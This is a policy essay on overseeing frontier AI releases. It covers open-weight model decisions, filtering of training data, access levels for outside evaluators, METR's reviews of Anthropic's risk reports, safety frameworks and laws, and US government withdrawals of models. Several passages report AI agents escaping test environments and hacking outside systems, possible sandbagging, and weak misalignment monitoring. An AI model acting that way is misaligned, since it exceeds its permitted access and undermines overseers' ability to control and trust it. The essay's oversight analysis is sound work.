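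OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that guided the decision. The first was whether an attacker could bring the larger model up to OpenAI's High level in either field. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not done so. The retrained copies did worse than o3, a closed model that was also below High. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Another open model already scored about as well on most tests, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capability.

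Publishing the model was reasonable on this evidence, but the evidence was reassuring mainly because the model was too weak to be dangerous. That reason will stop applying as models improve. A company that wanted to publish a model as strong as Astra would have to show that it had removed the dangerous abilities and that they stayed removed under a test like this one. No published method comes close to meeting that standard for hacking. The second question also becomes easier to pass with every open release, which is a common problem with judging a model by its marginal risk.

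Developers of open models say little about how they remove dangerous capabilities. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use some basic filtering for safety, citing documents on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models among others. GovAI lists filtering among five current safeguard practices. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that it worked. Outsiders cannot tell from these disclosures how long a filter would hold up after release.

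Specialised biological tools are worse protected. According to a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

### Choosing what to remove before testing the model

The most durable methods, such as filtering the training data, must start before the model is trained, and the developer can test the finished model only months later. If the tests show that the filter missed something, the developer can retrain the model at great expense, try unlearning, or keep the weights private and rely on ordinary safeguards. If the filter removed too much, the model will lack knowledge useful to researchers, and later training may not fully restore it.

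Earlier models therefore have to guide the choice of what to filter. If the current model is close to a threshold in virology, the developer has good reason to filter virology from the next model's training data, and the questions the current model answers best suggest which material matters. Small trial runs also help, because they can expose problems that tests on documents miss. Anthropic's two-step filter looked good on labelled documents, and the team did not discover its failure until they had trained a model on the filtered data.

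Small trials are a less certain guide to what happens in a much larger model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better in larger models, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues are more worried, because research on deliberately planted documents suggests that a roughly fixed number of them can influence a model of any size. If the same is true of documents that a filter misses, bigger models will need more accurate filters. The trends measured so far are encouraging, but they come from models far smaller than the ones that prompt these decisions.

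With separable training, a developer could test the model with its virology module switched on, see how dangerous it is, and only then decide who gets the module or whether to delete it before publishing the weights. A filtered model can't be compared with an unfiltered version, because nobody has built one. The developer still has to choose before training which subjects get a module, and it may not foresee every dangerous capability. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic had no particular reason to expect the jump in hacking ability that it found in Mythos Preview.

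## Who checks the developer's judgement?

The company that profits from releasing a model usually also writes the capability threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Even honest staff preparing a launch can lean towards reading ambiguous results as reassuring. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes the same pressure across the industry, writing that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would do it too much harm. Benton left Anthropic in August to join METR.

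Outsiders can correct for this only if they have enough access to form their own view and some power over the company, which can otherwise ignore them. Few have both. Evaluators working in a company's offices may see a great deal but cannot stop a release. The American government took two models off the market three days after their launch in June 2026, but by early November it had not published the framework it uses to vet new ones.

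### What outside evaluators get to see

Evaluators depend on the developer for access to the model, information about it and time to test it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
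|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Evaluators question the model and read its answers and written reasoning. They can use versions without refusals or classifiers | Broad description of the training data, details of the safeguards, and the company's statements about its own test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Evaluators can also retrain the model on their own data and see how probable it finds each word | Detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
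| AL3, "white-box" | Evaluators can also examine and change the model's internal signals, and test the classifiers separately | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Word probabilities are useful because ordinary testing can miss rare answers. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100). With AL2 access, a tester who knows which answer to look for can calculate how likely it is from the probabilities of its words. Retraining the model can also bring out abilities that it does not show in ordinary tests. White-box methods have helped researchers find possible sandbagging in open models, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model.

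Developers have reasons to hesitate to give evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, work out details of the model's design, or misuse a version that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts and requiring confidentiality agreements. They consider AL2 clearly achievable today. Their access levels are based on what companies have disclosed, so some evaluators may already have more access than the public knows.

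Under the EU's code of practice, 20 business days (about four weeks) counts as enough for most evaluations. Developers have often given outside evaluators much less. AISI and Apollo Research had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with Astra. With less than about three weeks, evaluators can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they mainly find obvious problems. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results describe a different model from the one released.

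Access to information varies just as much. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their classifiers and details of known weaknesses. On another occasion, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's.

Before Mythos 5 launched in June 2026, METR (2026) could question the model through an online interface and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and the tasks proved too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on evidence from Anthropic, whose judgement it was checking.

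### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In October it reached a similar verdict on the August report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

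The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. These criticisms matter more for future models than for those of July, because models' limited ability will be less reassuring with each generation. Anthropic will then have to rely on the parts of its case that the reviewers found weak.

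Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

Anthropic had announced a different arrangement five days earlier. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore decided to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff began working inside Anthropic, and that the company cannot veto their findings. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic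 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether the missing information mattered.

METR published its first results under these terms on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer with less access might have found the second conclusion much harder to reach.

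The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of such access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot weigh for themselves. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR does not profit from releasing the model.

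Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR is an example of this closeness. Such ties are hard to avoid, because many of the people who understand these models well enough to test them have worked for the companies that build them.

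Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Anthropic can release a model even if METR publishes a damning report about it.

METR can still be a meaningful check, because preparing records for an outsider can reveal what a developer missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, and that staff noticed this in August while assembling material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing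 else as serious.

Other developers have also allowed outside scrutiny, at least temporarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and other non-public information. The exercise was a pilot, and participation was voluntary.

### How good are the frameworks?

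People without special access can still read what the companies have promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Each of the 780 grades comes with quotations from the framework, an explanation and suggested improvements, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

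Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and a company combining the best practices would score 75%.

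None of the twelve companies scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified before, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important actions, including pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision.

The study measures what companies have written down, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic manages a third of its risks. Stelling and colleagues caution that their grades involve subjective judgement and that practice may differ from the documents. A company could raise its score by making promises it later breaks, and a careful company that writes little would score badly. The grades are also a year old, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and dropped its commitment to pause. But the criticism of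 vague wording has become more important, because lawmakers now rely on these documents.

### What the laws require

American state laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI build on the companies' own frameworks.

| Law | Timing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, which must also cover models used internally. Protect whistleblowers. Report safety incidents within 15 days |
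| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in California and New York, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | European Commission can enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 | Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and give outside evaluators appropriate access |

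The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of these laws sets the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Under California's law, a developer must describe how it manages risk and can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, a regulator would struggle to prove that the company broke it. The EU's code goes further by calling for measurable thresholds of acceptable risk, but developers still choose where to put them. The Illinois audits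 will have the same limitation if auditors check only whether a company followed its own rules.

One advantage of this approach is that a company policy is easier to correct than a statute, and lawmakers would probably have set poor thresholds in 2023, as some developers did. But fining a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less.

Critics think this has already happened. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports a charge by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends that framework as necessary for flexibility. The framework is not weaker in every respect, because it covers hacking, which Anthropic's main policy omits. Still, if regulators can enforce only the compliance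 framework, the company's stricter promises remain voluntary.

The EU can impose much larger penalties than New York. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. A large developer could treat New York's fine as a minor expense, but it could hardly dismiss losing the European market.

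The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, European regulators could do little about a model during development, even though OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards for a Critical model at that stage.

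Congress could replace the state laws altogether. A leaked draft federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would remove. Calvin objected that the bill also seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous release. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

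### The American government intervenes

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). It disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a jailbreak technique. The withdrawal lasted until 1 July. Around the same time, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls this arrangement a de facto licensing system.

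The government's role then seemed to grow. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials had begun choosing which companies could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. Both accounts could be accurate if officials only make requests, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products is unlikely to refuse a request.

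### The case for state authority

Unlike an evaluator or a company, a government can apply the same restriction to every domestic developer, so that a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one. It can also consider the total risk from all models, while each company has reason to look only at the risk its own model adds. Its intelligence agencies know more than any laboratory about who is trying to build weapons. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue, it is also a more legitimate judge of acceptable risk than a company.

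*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order creates the structure a workable system would need but fails to make it mandatory. A week after it appeared, the Commerce Department showed that the government could force a withdrawal anyway, using a law written for exports. But this did not create the predictable process that a mandatory framework could provide.

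Speed is another argument for intervention. A company that discovers a serious jailbreak after launch has a commercial reason to keep the product running while it works on a fix, and a regulator that can act within days can stop it from doing so. Without the government's evidence, it is much harder to judge whether this jailbreak justified withdrawing both models.

### The case against secret criteria

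Four days before the withdrawal, Heath (2026) wrote in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains its choice, and people affected can challenge the result in court, whereas a private request to a company leaves them much less to challenge.

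By mid-October, the government had not published the framework. Conner lists basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could affect the quality of testing, because Britain's AISI is one of the few bodies that regularly examine leading models before release. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still withholding the framework.

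In late June, Combs (2026) reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that the restrictions had quickly met opposition. Some of it came from an industry that had counted on Trump's hands-off approach. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes people in the industry who had begun to long for regulation like the previous administration's. Companies can plan around a rule, even a strict one, only if they know what it says.

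Licensing also raises a constitutional question when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. Without them, an official could block a model because of the opinions in its output and cite security.

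Some secrecy is justified. A government cannot publish its test questions about pathogens or the jailbreaks it has found, and developers could train their models to pass any test they had seen. It could still publish which models it reviews, how long a review may take, who decides, and what a company must do to bring a model back. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocked the known jailbreak almost every time, but another developer in the same position could not know what success rate the government had required, or whether it had based its decision on something else.
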